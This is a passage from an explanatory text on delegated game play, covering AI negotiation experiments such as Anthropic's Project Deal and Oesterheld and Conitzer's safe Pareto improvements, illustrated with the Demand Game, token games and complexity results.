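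If providers face each other repeatedly and are patient enough, they can approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difficulty is that providers can see that some clients have departed from the agreed behaviour, but not which provider advised them.

Shaki and colleagues solve this by putting one provider under review at a time and having it make test moves at secret, random moments. If another provider deviates at the same moment, the combined change is too large for the reviewed provider to have caused alone. The other providers then clear the one under review and review the next. If there are too many deviations but never a combined change this large, they punish the provider under review.

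### Telling an AI what you want from a deal

People who use language models to negotiate usually instruct them in words, but they face a similar choice about whether to tell the truth. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $20. Each tells an AI agent their limit, and the agents settle on the midpoint. If both are honest, the price is $15 and each gains $5. If the seller claims to need at least $16, the price rises to $18 and the seller gains $8. But if the buyer also exaggerates and claims a limit of $12, the agents find no price that suits both, and the buyer and seller miss out on the $10 they could have gained between them.

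This is a simple case of the race to the bottom that Hadfield and Koh warn about. They note that principals often want a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principals themselves. Users could stop just short of losing the deal if they could predict each other's claims, but they usually can't.

Researchers have begun running experiments in which people choose such instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants in an international competition wrote prompts for language-model negotiators and refined them over several attempts. The resulting agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times in a range of scenarios. The setup is close to an instruction game with human principals, except that the participants wrote free text instead of entering a number.

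A good result may come from the instruction or from the model that carries it out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tries to separate these two causes in bargaining between supply-chain firms. It compares more and less capable models, models from different companies, and different prompts. The core experiment has 16 conditions, which combine two types of buyer (high or low demand), two choices of who makes the first offer, and four combinations of patience.

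For each condition, theory predicts when the firms should agree, what kind of contract they should sign and how they should divide the gains. In some conditions, buyers should reveal their true demand, and in others high-demand and low-demand buyers should behave alike. The prompts give the agents all the facts of the game but not the equilibrium strategy, which they have to work out themselves. The paper warns against treating an agent's share of the gains as evidence of a natural bias in the model, because buyers and sellers get different prompts.

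In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's AI model Claude spent a week negotiating for employees in its San Francisco office, buying and selling real goods. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026), each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. A participant could have exaggerated in that interview, as the seller of the lamp did.

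The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Some participants had Opus, a stronger version of Claude, and others had Haiku, a weaker one. On average, Opus agents made about two more deals, earned $2.68 more per item sold, and paid $2.45 less per item bought.

These figures compare models, not instructions, but they suggest users may struggle to choose instructions well. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. A user who wants to profit from a false report in Kolumbus and Nisan's model has to predict how the other side's program will respond to it. That will be difficult for someone who can't tell how well their own agent is doing.

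## What can be guaranteed when nobody knows how the game will be played?

The principals in the earlier examples chose their instructions by predicting how the representatives would play. A firm's owner could work out how much the rival's manager would produce, and Kolumbus and Nisan picked classes of games in which learning programs have predictable long-run averages. When a game has several equilibria, principals often can't make such a prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what principals can still achieve without one.

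Without a prediction of how the game will be played, it is hard to tell whether a deal is worth accepting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone expects both players to defect, so an agreement to cooperate is clearly an improvement. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why they might not. The drivers may have no idea how the game would otherwise go, and so have nothing to compare the coin toss with. If each is confident that the other will swerve, both will turn it down. Even a driver who privately fears a crash has a reason to feign confidence to get better terms.

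More game theory is unlikely to settle how a game will be played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls equilibrium selection an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem.

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each parliament appoints a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and Bob in Bobbesia, and trusts its commission's judgement more than its own. The commissions decide whether to demand the desert or hold back, and whether to raise an army.

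| True objectives | Army, demand | Army, hold back | No army, demand | No army, hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, hold back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, hold back** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, in which case the invader gains 5 and the victim loses 5. If both countries arm and demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3. If both demand it and neither has an army, there is no war and each gets 1.

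Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so Alice and Bob will raise armies. That leaves the four cells in the top left corner. There, each commission wants to demand the desert if the other holds back, but not otherwise. In one equilibrium Aliceland gets the desert, and in another Bobbesia does. In a third, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country averages 0.75. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the symmetry of this game might be a reason to expect the third equilibrium, but they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity. They argue that in many games it isn't clear which equilibrium to expect.

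A fixed settlement may not satisfy both parliaments. No outcome is worth more than 2 in total, but if each parliament believes that its commission would win the desert, each will hold out for 2.

Disarmament alone has a similar problem. Suppose the parliaments forbid armies and leave the commissions' objectives as they are. Demanding the desert then strictly dominates holding back, because it yields 1 instead of 0 if the other side makes a demand, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Both commissions make demands, and each country gets 1. That is better than war, but a country that would otherwise have won the desert ends up 1 worse off.

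Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to forbid armies and also tell the commissions to dislike the harmless clash as much as they would have disliked a war:

| Assigned objectives | No army, demand | No army, hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **No army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, hold back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left corner of the original table, so Alice and Bob face the same problem as before under different names. If they would both have made demands with armies behind them, we can expect them both to make demands without armies. If Alice would have held back, we can expect her to hold back now. The parliaments judge the results by their true objectives:

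| What the commissions would have done | True payoffs with armies | True payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so the parliaments don't need to know which row they are in. The commissions will clash as often as they would have gone to war, and each country keeps the same chance of getting the desert. If the commissions would have played the random equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. DiGiovanni emphasises in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

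Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, since an unarmed Aliceland would lose 5 to an armed Bobbesia. The commissions must also actually dislike the clash. Parliament could pay Alice according to the assigned table, but if she cared more about her country than her pay, she would know that a clash does Aliceland no harm and would make demands more freely. Bobbesia could then get 1 instead of 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that outsiders would need a detailed view of how a representative makes decisions to be sure that it follows an altered objective, and that this seems unattainable when people with a stake in the outcome make the decision themselves. They turn to token games, which don't change the players' objectives.

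### What makes an improvement safe

Write Γ for the original game and Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in it. The principals don't know Π(Γ) and may be unable even to attach probabilities to the possibilities. Let Γˢ be a new game in which the representatives choose from some or all of the original actions, possibly with different assigned objectives. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, with certainty,

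uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal i.

An SPI is strict if at least one principal has some chance of doing better. The new instructions in the Demand Game are a strict SPI if there was any chance of war. The u in this definition stands for the principals' true objectives. The assigned objectives matter only because they affect Π(Γˢ).

A principal can choose an SPI for the same reason that a player can reject a dominated action. Aliceland's parliament might have several theories about how commissions behave, including one that predicts war and another that predicts Bob will back down. The new instructions do at least as well as the old ones under every theory, and better under some. The parliament can therefore choose the new instructions without deciding how likely each theory is.

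Others have defined safe Pareto improvements more broadly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) includes any change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two programs could work out what they would normally do and, if they would have failed to coordinate, replace that outcome with one that is better for both. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) let an outsider choose the game. A friend of two players, for instance, might choose whether they play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The outsider could judge the outcome by the preferences of one player, both or neither.

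### Linking the outcomes of two games

The argument in the Demand Game relied on a claim about two games at once: if one would end in war, the other will end in a harmless clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this an outcome correspondence. They write Γ ~Φ Γ′, where Φ takes each outcome of Γ and returns a set of outcomes of Γ′. The claim is that

Π(Γ′) will be in Φ(Π(Γ)), with certainty.

If the set has one member, the claim is an exact prediction. If it contains every outcome of Γ′, the claim gives no information, and if it is empty, the outcome we started with never happens.

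Correspondences can form a chain. In the Demand Game, two of them lead from the original game to the new one. The first goes from the full table to its top left corner. It assigns the empty set to every outcome in which a country has no army and matches each remaining outcome with itself. The second goes from that corner to the new game and matches war with the unarmed clash.

A correspondence Φ is Pareto-improving if every outcome in Φ(a) gives every principal at least as much as a does. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove (Theorem 3) that a new game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ exactly when some Pareto-improving correspondence links Γ to Γˢ.

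1. Suppose there is such a correspondence, and the original game would have ended in some outcome a. The new game must then end in one of the outcomes in Φ(a), and all of these are at least as good as a for every principal. This is true whatever a is, so Γˢ is an SPI.
2. Suppose instead that Γˢ is an SPI. For each outcome a of the original game, let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of the new game that are at least as good as a for every principal. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. Because Γˢ is an SPI, the new outcome is certain to be at least as good as the old one, so it is certain to be in Φ(Π(Γ)), and the correspondence holds.

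The first part gives a way to prove that a change is safe. The second part implies that anyone who believes a change is safe is committed to some belief about how play in the two games is related. This belief may be trivial. If one outcome is best for every principal, the principals can order their representatives to bring it about, regardless of how the game would otherwise have gone. In other cases, the principals need assumptions about their representatives.

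### Two assumptions about representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing one from the game doesn't change how they play. We can apply this assumption repeatedly, as in the Temptation Game.

The second concerns isomorphic games. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming actions and then, for each player separately, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. In symbols,

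uᵢ(a) = λᵢ u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ, with every λᵢ above 0.

In the Demand Game, the numbers didn't change, so each λ was 1 and each c was 0. The assumption is that representatives will play two games the same way if the games are isomorphic and have no strictly dominated actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld build both assumptions into their definition. They remove the dominated actions from each game and then look for one of two relationships. In a simple SPI, every remaining outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every remaining outcome of the old one. Telling both representatives to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. The Demand Game has no simple SPI, because each country would have to get at least 2. It does have an isomorphism SPI, in which each outcome only has to be at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the old game.

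### When might dominated actions matter?

Game theorists have rarely questioned the elimination of strictly dominated actions, and it is implicit in Nash equilibrium, since no equilibrium includes an action it removes. It becomes less plausible if the representatives can make commitments, hire their own representatives, or play repeatedly. In the Temptation Game, refraining was a dominated action, but Player 1 gained by publicly committing to it. If Alice could commit to an action before Bob chose, she might also gain by committing to a dominated one.

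It might seem natural to extend the assumption to weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if another action never does worse and sometimes does better. But the result can then depend on which action we cross out first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we cross out Top first, Right is at least as good as Left for the column player in both remaining rows and better in one, so we cross out Left. If we cross out Bottom first, we cross out Right for the same reason. Anyone who made the assumption for weak dominance would have to conclude that the column player plays neither Left nor Right. Strict dominance never leads to this contradiction, because the order of elimination does not affect what remains. This is also true if we remove actions strictly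 dominated by a random mixture of other actions.

The two assumptions are also too weak in some cases. Suppose Alice has a second way to invade that gives the same payoffs as the first against an armed opponent and slightly different ones against an unarmed opponent. Crossing out dominated actions now leaves Alice with three options instead of two. The unarmed game is no longer isomorphic to what remains, so the assumptions no longer imply the earlier SPI, although nothing important has changed. We could restore the SPI by also assuming that duplicate actions make no difference. But Alice might use either kind of invasion, so the correspondence would have to match both with the same unarmed demand.

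### When might names matter?

Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Two people who will win a prize if they name the same side of a coin may both say heads. Heads and tails are interchangeable in a payoff table, so a theory based only on payoffs leaves out whatever helped them coordinate.

This could undermine the SPI in the Demand Game. Suppose that with armies involved, Alice would have held back while Bob demanded the desert, giving Bobbesia 2. Without soldiers, Alice might feel bolder and make a demand too, even though her pay would fall just as far if both commissions made demands. Bobbesia would then get 1. The new instructions still protect both countries from the worst outcome, since neither can get less than 0, but they are no longer certain to be an improvement.

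Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context affects play, we should treat it as part of the description of the game. The assumption would then apply only to games with the same context, or the principals would have to find a way to carry the context over to the new game. The paper assumes that no relevant context exists. Real parliaments couldn't assume this, and would have to ask whether their commissions treat an unarmed clash differently from a war for reasons unrelated to pay.

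The second assumption also rules out representatives who compare the two sides' payoffs, because each player's payoffs can be rescaled separately. If Alice and Bob always chose the most equal outcome, multiplying only Bob's payoffs by ten could change their choice, even though the two games would be isomorphic.

### Games with interchangeable actions

Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself, because every payoff stays the same if both players replace Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. If we assumed that representatives' play matches under every isomorphism, a representative who plays Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play matches under at least one isomorphism.

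The principals don't need to know which isomorphism applies, because if one makes everybody better off, all the others do too. Two isomorphisms between the same games can differ only by a reshuffling of the original game onto itself, as in the Rock–Paper–Scissors example, and such a reshuffling never changes anyone's payoffs.

This argument requires both representatives to use the same isomorphism. Suppose each must pick one of two identical red doors, and each gets 1 if they pick the same door and 0 otherwise. The principals can replace the red doors with blue ones, where each gets 2 for a match. If the representatives translate between the colours in the same way, a match on red becomes a match on blue, and the change is an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) allow each player's action to follow a different isomorphism. A match on red could then become a mismatch on blue, and the guarantee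 would no longer hold.

### Can representatives satisfy both assumptions?

The results would be worthless if the two assumptions contradicted each other. To argue that they don't, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative has a book of games. Each page contains a game without strictly dominated actions and the action the representative should take in it. No two games in a book are isomorphic, but every game without strictly dominated actions is isomorphic to one of them, so the book may need infinitely many pages. The representative uses it as follows.

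1. Cross out the strictly dominated actions in the game at hand until none are left.
2. Find the page with a game isomorphic to what remains.
3. Translate the action on that page back into the game at hand, and take it.

If several translations are possible, all representatives choose among them by the same rule.

Removing a dominated action beforehand doesn't change how these representatives play, because they would have crossed it out anyway and reached the same page. They also use the same page for any two isomorphic games, so they play both the same way. Both assumptions therefore hold.

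Alice's and Bob's books contain the same games, but can list any action next to each one. Both books may list the demand on the relevant page, in which case the two countries go to war by default. The assumptions require the representatives to be consistent from one game to the next, which is a much weaker condition than playing well together. This thought experiment can't show whether people or programs are consistent in this way.

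Stronger assumptions don't always help. For example, we could assume that representatives always reach a Nash equilibrium without randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this assumption questionable when a game has several equilibria. In the Demand Game, it would also rule out war, so the new instructions would have nothing to improve.

They also consider an assumption that links games that aren't isomorphic. In their example, two players face much the same choice as the deer hunters:

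| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt deer | 8, 8 | 9, 8 |
| Row hunts deer, column hunts hares | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Row hunts hares, column hunts deer | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both hunt hares | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Every change between the versions favours hunting deer. So it seems reasonable to assume that anyone who would hunt deer in the first version would also do so in the second, while someone who would hunt hares in the first might do either. Even under this assumption, the second version isn't an SPI. If both players would have hunted hares in the first version and only the row player switches to deer, their payoffs fall from 7 each to 1 and 3.

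Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, for any finite set of games, a few simple rules, such as joining two links into a chain, are enough to find every guarantee that follows from the assumptions discussed here.

### Changing only one side's objective

In the Demand Game, both parliaments had to change their instructions. A one-sided SPI, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call unilateral, changes only one representative's available actions or objective. The other players can instruct their representatives as usual, or play in person after seeing what the first player has done.

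The Simple Temptation Game has a one-sided SPI. When Player 1 made its robot refrain, the payoffs rose from (1, 2) to (4, 4). This relied only on eliminating dominated actions, because both versions of the game had a single solution. In the *Complicated Temptation Game*, the robots also have to choose between two projects. Player 1 prefers project 1 and Player 2 prefers project 2, but the robots do better if they work on the same one. As before, T means grabbing the resource, R refraining, C controlling access and F leaving it free, and the numbers stand for the projects.

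| True objectives | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

Grabbing is better for Player 1 than refraining whatever Player 2's robot does, so we can eliminate R1 and R2. Control is then better for Player 2 than free access, so we can also eliminate F1 and F2. The robots could still both work on project 1, for payoffs of (4, 2), both work on project 2, for (2, 4), or fail to coordinate, for (1, 1). Dominance doesn't determine which of these will happen.

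Player 1could forbid its robot to grab. Player 2's robot would respond by leaving access free, and both players would get more than before for each pair of projects the robots might choose. But the robots might not choose the same projects as before. By default, Player 1's robot works on project 1 if it thinks the other robot is more than 25 percent likely to do so. When R1 and R2 replace T1 and T2, this threshold rises to one third, so a robot that put the chance at 30 percent would switch to project 2. Player 1's payoff would fall from 4 to 3 if both robots moved from project 1 to project 2, and Player 2's would fall from 4 to 3 if they moved the other way.

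Player 1 can prevent this by also changing the robot's objective. The robot may only refrain, and it values the outcomes with free access at 4, 1, 1 and 2, as it would have valued the corresponding outcomes with controlled access:

| Assigned objective for robot 1, true objective for robot 2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **R2** | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |

The table leaves out C1 and C2, which give both players 0 when robot 1 refrains and which free access therefore strictly dominates. Robot 1's numbers are now the same as in the original contest between T and C, and Player 2's are all exactly 1 higher. The two games are isomorphic, so the robots should choose the same projects as they would have by default:

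| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | True payoffs by default | True payoffs under the new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain in every row. By design, the robot now values every outcome less than Player 1 does. If it knew how much Player 1 really gained from free access, it might choose a different project.

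This example works partly by luck, because Player 2's objective doesn't change and Player 2's payoffs already had to fit the original pattern. If (R2, F2) had been worth 6 to Player 2 instead of 5, the two games would not have been isomorphic, and this instruction would have lost its guarantee.

### Why not just move first?

If Player 1 can make a visible commitment, it has a simpler option, which is to order its robot to play R1. The best reply for Player 2's robot is F1, which gives Player 1 5 for certain. Under the SPI, Player 1 gets 5 only if both robots choose project 1, and otherwise gets 2 or 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that many situations are best analyzed with one player moving first, but they doubt that the committing player can always count on a best reply.

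Player 2 might have expected to get 4 from project 2 and now gets 3. They could retaliate by controlling access anyway, in which case they would lose the 3 and Player 1 would lose all 5. If Player 1 thinks retaliation is more than 40 percent likely, the order to play R1 is worth less than 3 on average. Player 1 would then do better with the SPI as long as the robots choose the same project, even if it is Player 2's favourite.

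A Player 2 who cared only about the payoffs in the table would not retaliate once the order was in place. But Player 2 may have committed beforehand to punishing any commitment that leaves them worse off, which is much simpler to arrange than giving a robot a new objective. Anger and a sense of fairness can also lead people to retaliate even if they never planned to.

The standard evidence comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, so the proposer should be able to keep nearly everything. In experiments, however, people often split the money equally, as if the proposer had gained little or nothing from moving first.

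It is less clear that representatives would retaliate in the same way. Some managers in the Berlin experiment did, but the proposers in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment expected delegates to put up with tough offers. A program that maximised Player 2's payoff in the table would never retaliate unless Player 2 had told it to.

Reputation gives Player 2 a reason to resist. If Player 2 will face other committing players in future, it benefits from being known to resist them, even if resisting leaves it worse off today. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect that Player 2 would instead like to be known for going along with SPIs, because that encourages others to offer changes from which Player 2 can only gain.

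## When do safe improvements exist, and must objectives be altered to get them?

The Demand Game has a safe improvement because it contains a harmless copy of itself, in which the commissions can make the same demands without armies. Many games contain no such copy, and finding one can be hard.

If the representatives satisfy the two assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games, principals who are willing to alter objectives can search as follows.

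1. Cross out strictly dominated actions until none are left.
2. Pair each surviving action with one of the same player's actions in the full game, without using any action twice.
3. Compare each surviving outcome with its counterpart. By the principals' true objectives, the counterpart must never be worse for anyone, and must sometimes be better for someone.

If a pairing passes, the principals restrict their representatives to the paired actions and assign them the payoffs of the surviving outcomes, as the parliaments did in the Demand Game.

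This search fails if the first step eliminates nothing. The pairing then only rearranges the game's outcomes, so a principal's payoff can rise for one outcome only if it falls for another. The first step eliminates nothing in ordinary Chicken, so that game has no safe improvement of this kind.

The first and third steps are quick, but the second can involve a huge number of pairings. If each of two players has four actions, two of which survive, there are 12 ways to pair one player's actions and 144 ways to pair both players' actions. If each player has 20 actions, 10 of which survive, there are about 450 billion trillion ways to pair both players' actions.

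Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether any pairing works is NP-complete, even with two players and even if only one representative's objective may change. This means a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

Their proof relies on one of these, the subgraph isomorphism problem, which asks whether a large network contains a copy of a smaller one. For example, given a diagram of friendships among five people, we might look for five employees of a large company who have at least the same friendships. We can write each network as a table with a row and a column for every person, with a 1 where two people are friends and a 0 where they aren't. A copy has to match every 1 in the small table with a 1 in the large one, but a 0 can match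 either. If the entries were payoffs, this rule would mean that no payoff may fall. A method that always found safe improvements quickly could therefore also be used to find copies of networks quickly.

The problem is easy if few actions survive. With m actions in total and l of them surviving, the work grows at most like m to the power l. If four actions survive, doubling the total number of actions multiplies the work by at most about 16. These results assume that the game is given as a full payoff table. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is harder still for games described more compactly, such as by a formula.

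### Replacing one outcome at a time

The search becomes much easier if the principals can change each outcome individually. In a token game, the representatives choose among tokens that do nothing by themselves, such as cards marked "demand" and "hold back". The principals promise beforehand to translate each combination of tokens into an outcome of the real game or a lottery over several outcomes.

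Oesterheld and Conitzer first studied token games in which the principals can also assign their representatives any objectives. The principals can tell the representatives to treat a pair of "demand" cards as being as bad as war, but translate that pair into a peaceful compromise. Every other combination of cards can keep its old meaning.

A strict safe improvement then exists whenever some outcome that might occur is inefficient, meaning that a lottery over the game's outcomes would give every principal at least as much on average and at least one of them more. The principals can check this with linear programming, a fast standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the lottery's probabilities, which must add up to 1 and give each principal at least as much on average as the outcome being tested. The program finds the largest possible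 total gain over that outcome, and if the gain is above zero, the outcome is inefficient.

This works only if translating cards into actions leaves the payoffs unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this may not be true in Chicken, where drivers win admiration for accepting a serious risk. Drivers who settled the matter with cards might not win that admiration.

### What safety costs

Even with token games and free choice of objectives, principals can't always get as much as they could by gambling on a prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a game in which each representative has three actions, a, b and c. If both choose c, each principal gets 3. If only one does, that representative's principal gets −100 and the other principal gets 10. The remaining payoffs are:

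| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Action a strictly dominates c, and removing c leaves a version of Chicken. Suppose each principal wins 4 in 40 percent of cases and the representatives crash in the other 20 percent. Each principal then gets 0.6 on average. If the principals knew these probabilities, both would gladly tell their representatives to play c, which would give each principal 3.

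But this isn't a safe improvement, because a principal who would have won 4 now gets only 3. Both (4, 0) and (0, 4) are efficient, so a safe change must leave them alone and can only replace the crash with something better, such as (3, 3). Each principal then averages 2.2, which is 0.8 less than the 3 they would get from the unsafe change.

Their Theorem 15 describes averages that two principals can reach safely without relying on exact probabilities. If some lottery is at least as good for both as anything that might happen by default, they can agree on it outright. Otherwise, as in this game, we can find a region within safe reach by drawing two lines:

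1. Take principal 1's worst and best possible default payoffs, which are −5 and 4.
2. Find the most that principal 2 can get alongside each of them. This is 4.3 when principal 1 gets −5, and 0 when principal 1 gets 4.
3. Draw a straight line between (−5, 4.3) and (4, 0).
4. Draw a second line in the same way with the principals' roles reversed.

The principals can safely reach any pair of averages that lies below both lines and improves on their default averages. The lines cross at about (1.29, 1.29), so if both principals average less than 1.29 by default, they can safely raise both averages to about 1.29, whatever mixture of crashes and victories produced the default averages.

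They may be able to do better, as they did when the victories were evenly shared. But suppose principal 1 would win 70 percent of the time and the representatives would crash the other 30 percent. The principals can't take anything from principal 1's victories, so they can compensate principal 2 only when there would have been a crash. In that case, the best equal division they can safely reach is about 1.29 each.

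### Drawing conclusions from many assumptions

In *Choosing What Game to Play*, Oesterheld and Conitzer also studied how an outsider can tell whether one game is certain to turn out better than another, given assumptions that each link the outcomes of two games.

They proved that this problem is co-NP-complete if the assumptions can be of any kind. We can refute a supposed safe improvement by finding one combination of outcomes across all the games that fits every assumption but in which the improvement fails. To prove that it is safe, we must rule out every such combination.

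Simple reasoning from one game to the next can miss safe improvements. Suppose three games can each end in red, green or blue, and a fourth can also end in gold, the outcome everyone prefers. Suppose also that no two of the four games will end in the same colour. The first three must then use up red, green and blue, so the fourth must end in gold. We can't discover this by combining links between pairs of games two at a time, because two links cover at most three games. If we leave out any one of the first three, the fourth could still end in red, green or blue.

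The assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games don't cause this problem. They are max-closed, which means we can order each game's outcomes so that, if an assumption allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the later outcome from each game. The "different colours" assumption lacks this property because it allows red with green and green with red, but not green with green. Max-closedness is why simple rules for combining links are enough, and it makes the search efficient if the games are already listed. The earlier problem was hard because principals who can alter objectives have so many possible games to choose from.

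### Promises that anyone can check

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that an observer can verify afterwards by watching what the players do. This avoids the difficulty of proving that someone's objective has changed. A court could enforce such a promise, or players could keep it to protect their reputations. The players can keep their own objectives and don't need representatives.

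The simplest promise is to give up some actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 had to forbid its robot to grab the resource and also alter the robot's objective. But if Player 1 always got 2 when its robot refrained, access was free and the robots chose different projects, forbidding the robot to grab would be enough. Both players' payoffs would then be exactly 1 higher than in the original contest between T and C, so the two contests would be isomorphic without changing the robot's objective.

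Payoffs rarely match this closely, and it can be hard to tell when they do. Checking whether a given disarmament is safe is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are identical except for the names of their points, even if only one player gives up a single action. Computer scientists believe that graph isomorphism is harder than problems with fast general solutions but easier than NP-complete ones. Deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even if there are only two players and only one of them may disarm.

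Players can also use a token game without altering anyone's objective. They write their choices on cards, turn the cards over together, and carry out what they promised to do for that combination of choices. If the promise involves a lottery, they can use public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss so that everyone can check the result.

In this kind of token game, players can't be told to dislike a pair of cards that leads to a good outcome, because they care about the real consequences. The new payoffs must therefore themselves form a game isomorphic to the original. This means that for each player there are constants m > 0 and b such that every old payoff v becomes mv + b.

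This restriction rules out many improvements. Suppose two surviving outcomes with different payoffs are both efficient. Neither can change, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. Each player's formula must then keep two different payoffs fixed, and a straight-line formula that does this keeps every payoff fixed. The Demand Game has three such outcomes, so token games alone can't improve it safely.

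Despite this, token games are easy to analyse. Linear programming can determine whether a suitable set of lotteries exists in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. It can also find the best set by a given standard, such as the players' average total payoff. If the players don't use lotteries, so that each combination of cards must lead to a definite outcome, the problem still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. It becomes NP-complete when the number of players isn't fixed and the game's description lists only the nonzero payoffs.

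The last kind of promise depends on what a player would otherwise have done. For instance, a player might have announced that they would follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. They could then promise, "If the paper recommends T1, I'll play R1, and if it recommends T2, I'll play R2." Once the paper appears, anyone can check whether they kept the promise.

If only one player can reveal their default choice in this way, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. It is easy if every player can, because the players can then promise to replace any inefficient outcome with a better one, so a safe improvement exists whenever an inefficient outcome survives elimination. They don't have to assume that anyone plays isomorphic games alike, because their original choices directly determine the new outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation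 programs use a similar idea.

However, the players' original choices must be genuine. If two drivers in Chicken only had to announce what they would have done, and knew they would no longer crash if both said "keep going", both would have a good reason to say it.

### Chicken with Concede

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players exchange money, destroy it, or bring in an outsider. They begin with a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has an extra action:

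| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never wants to concede, because swerving yields 1 instead of 0 if Player 1 dares, and 3 instead of 0 if Player 1 swerves. We can therefore cross out Concede. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can share it if they can make payments to each other.

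They agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" cards and turn every original payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Cards | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
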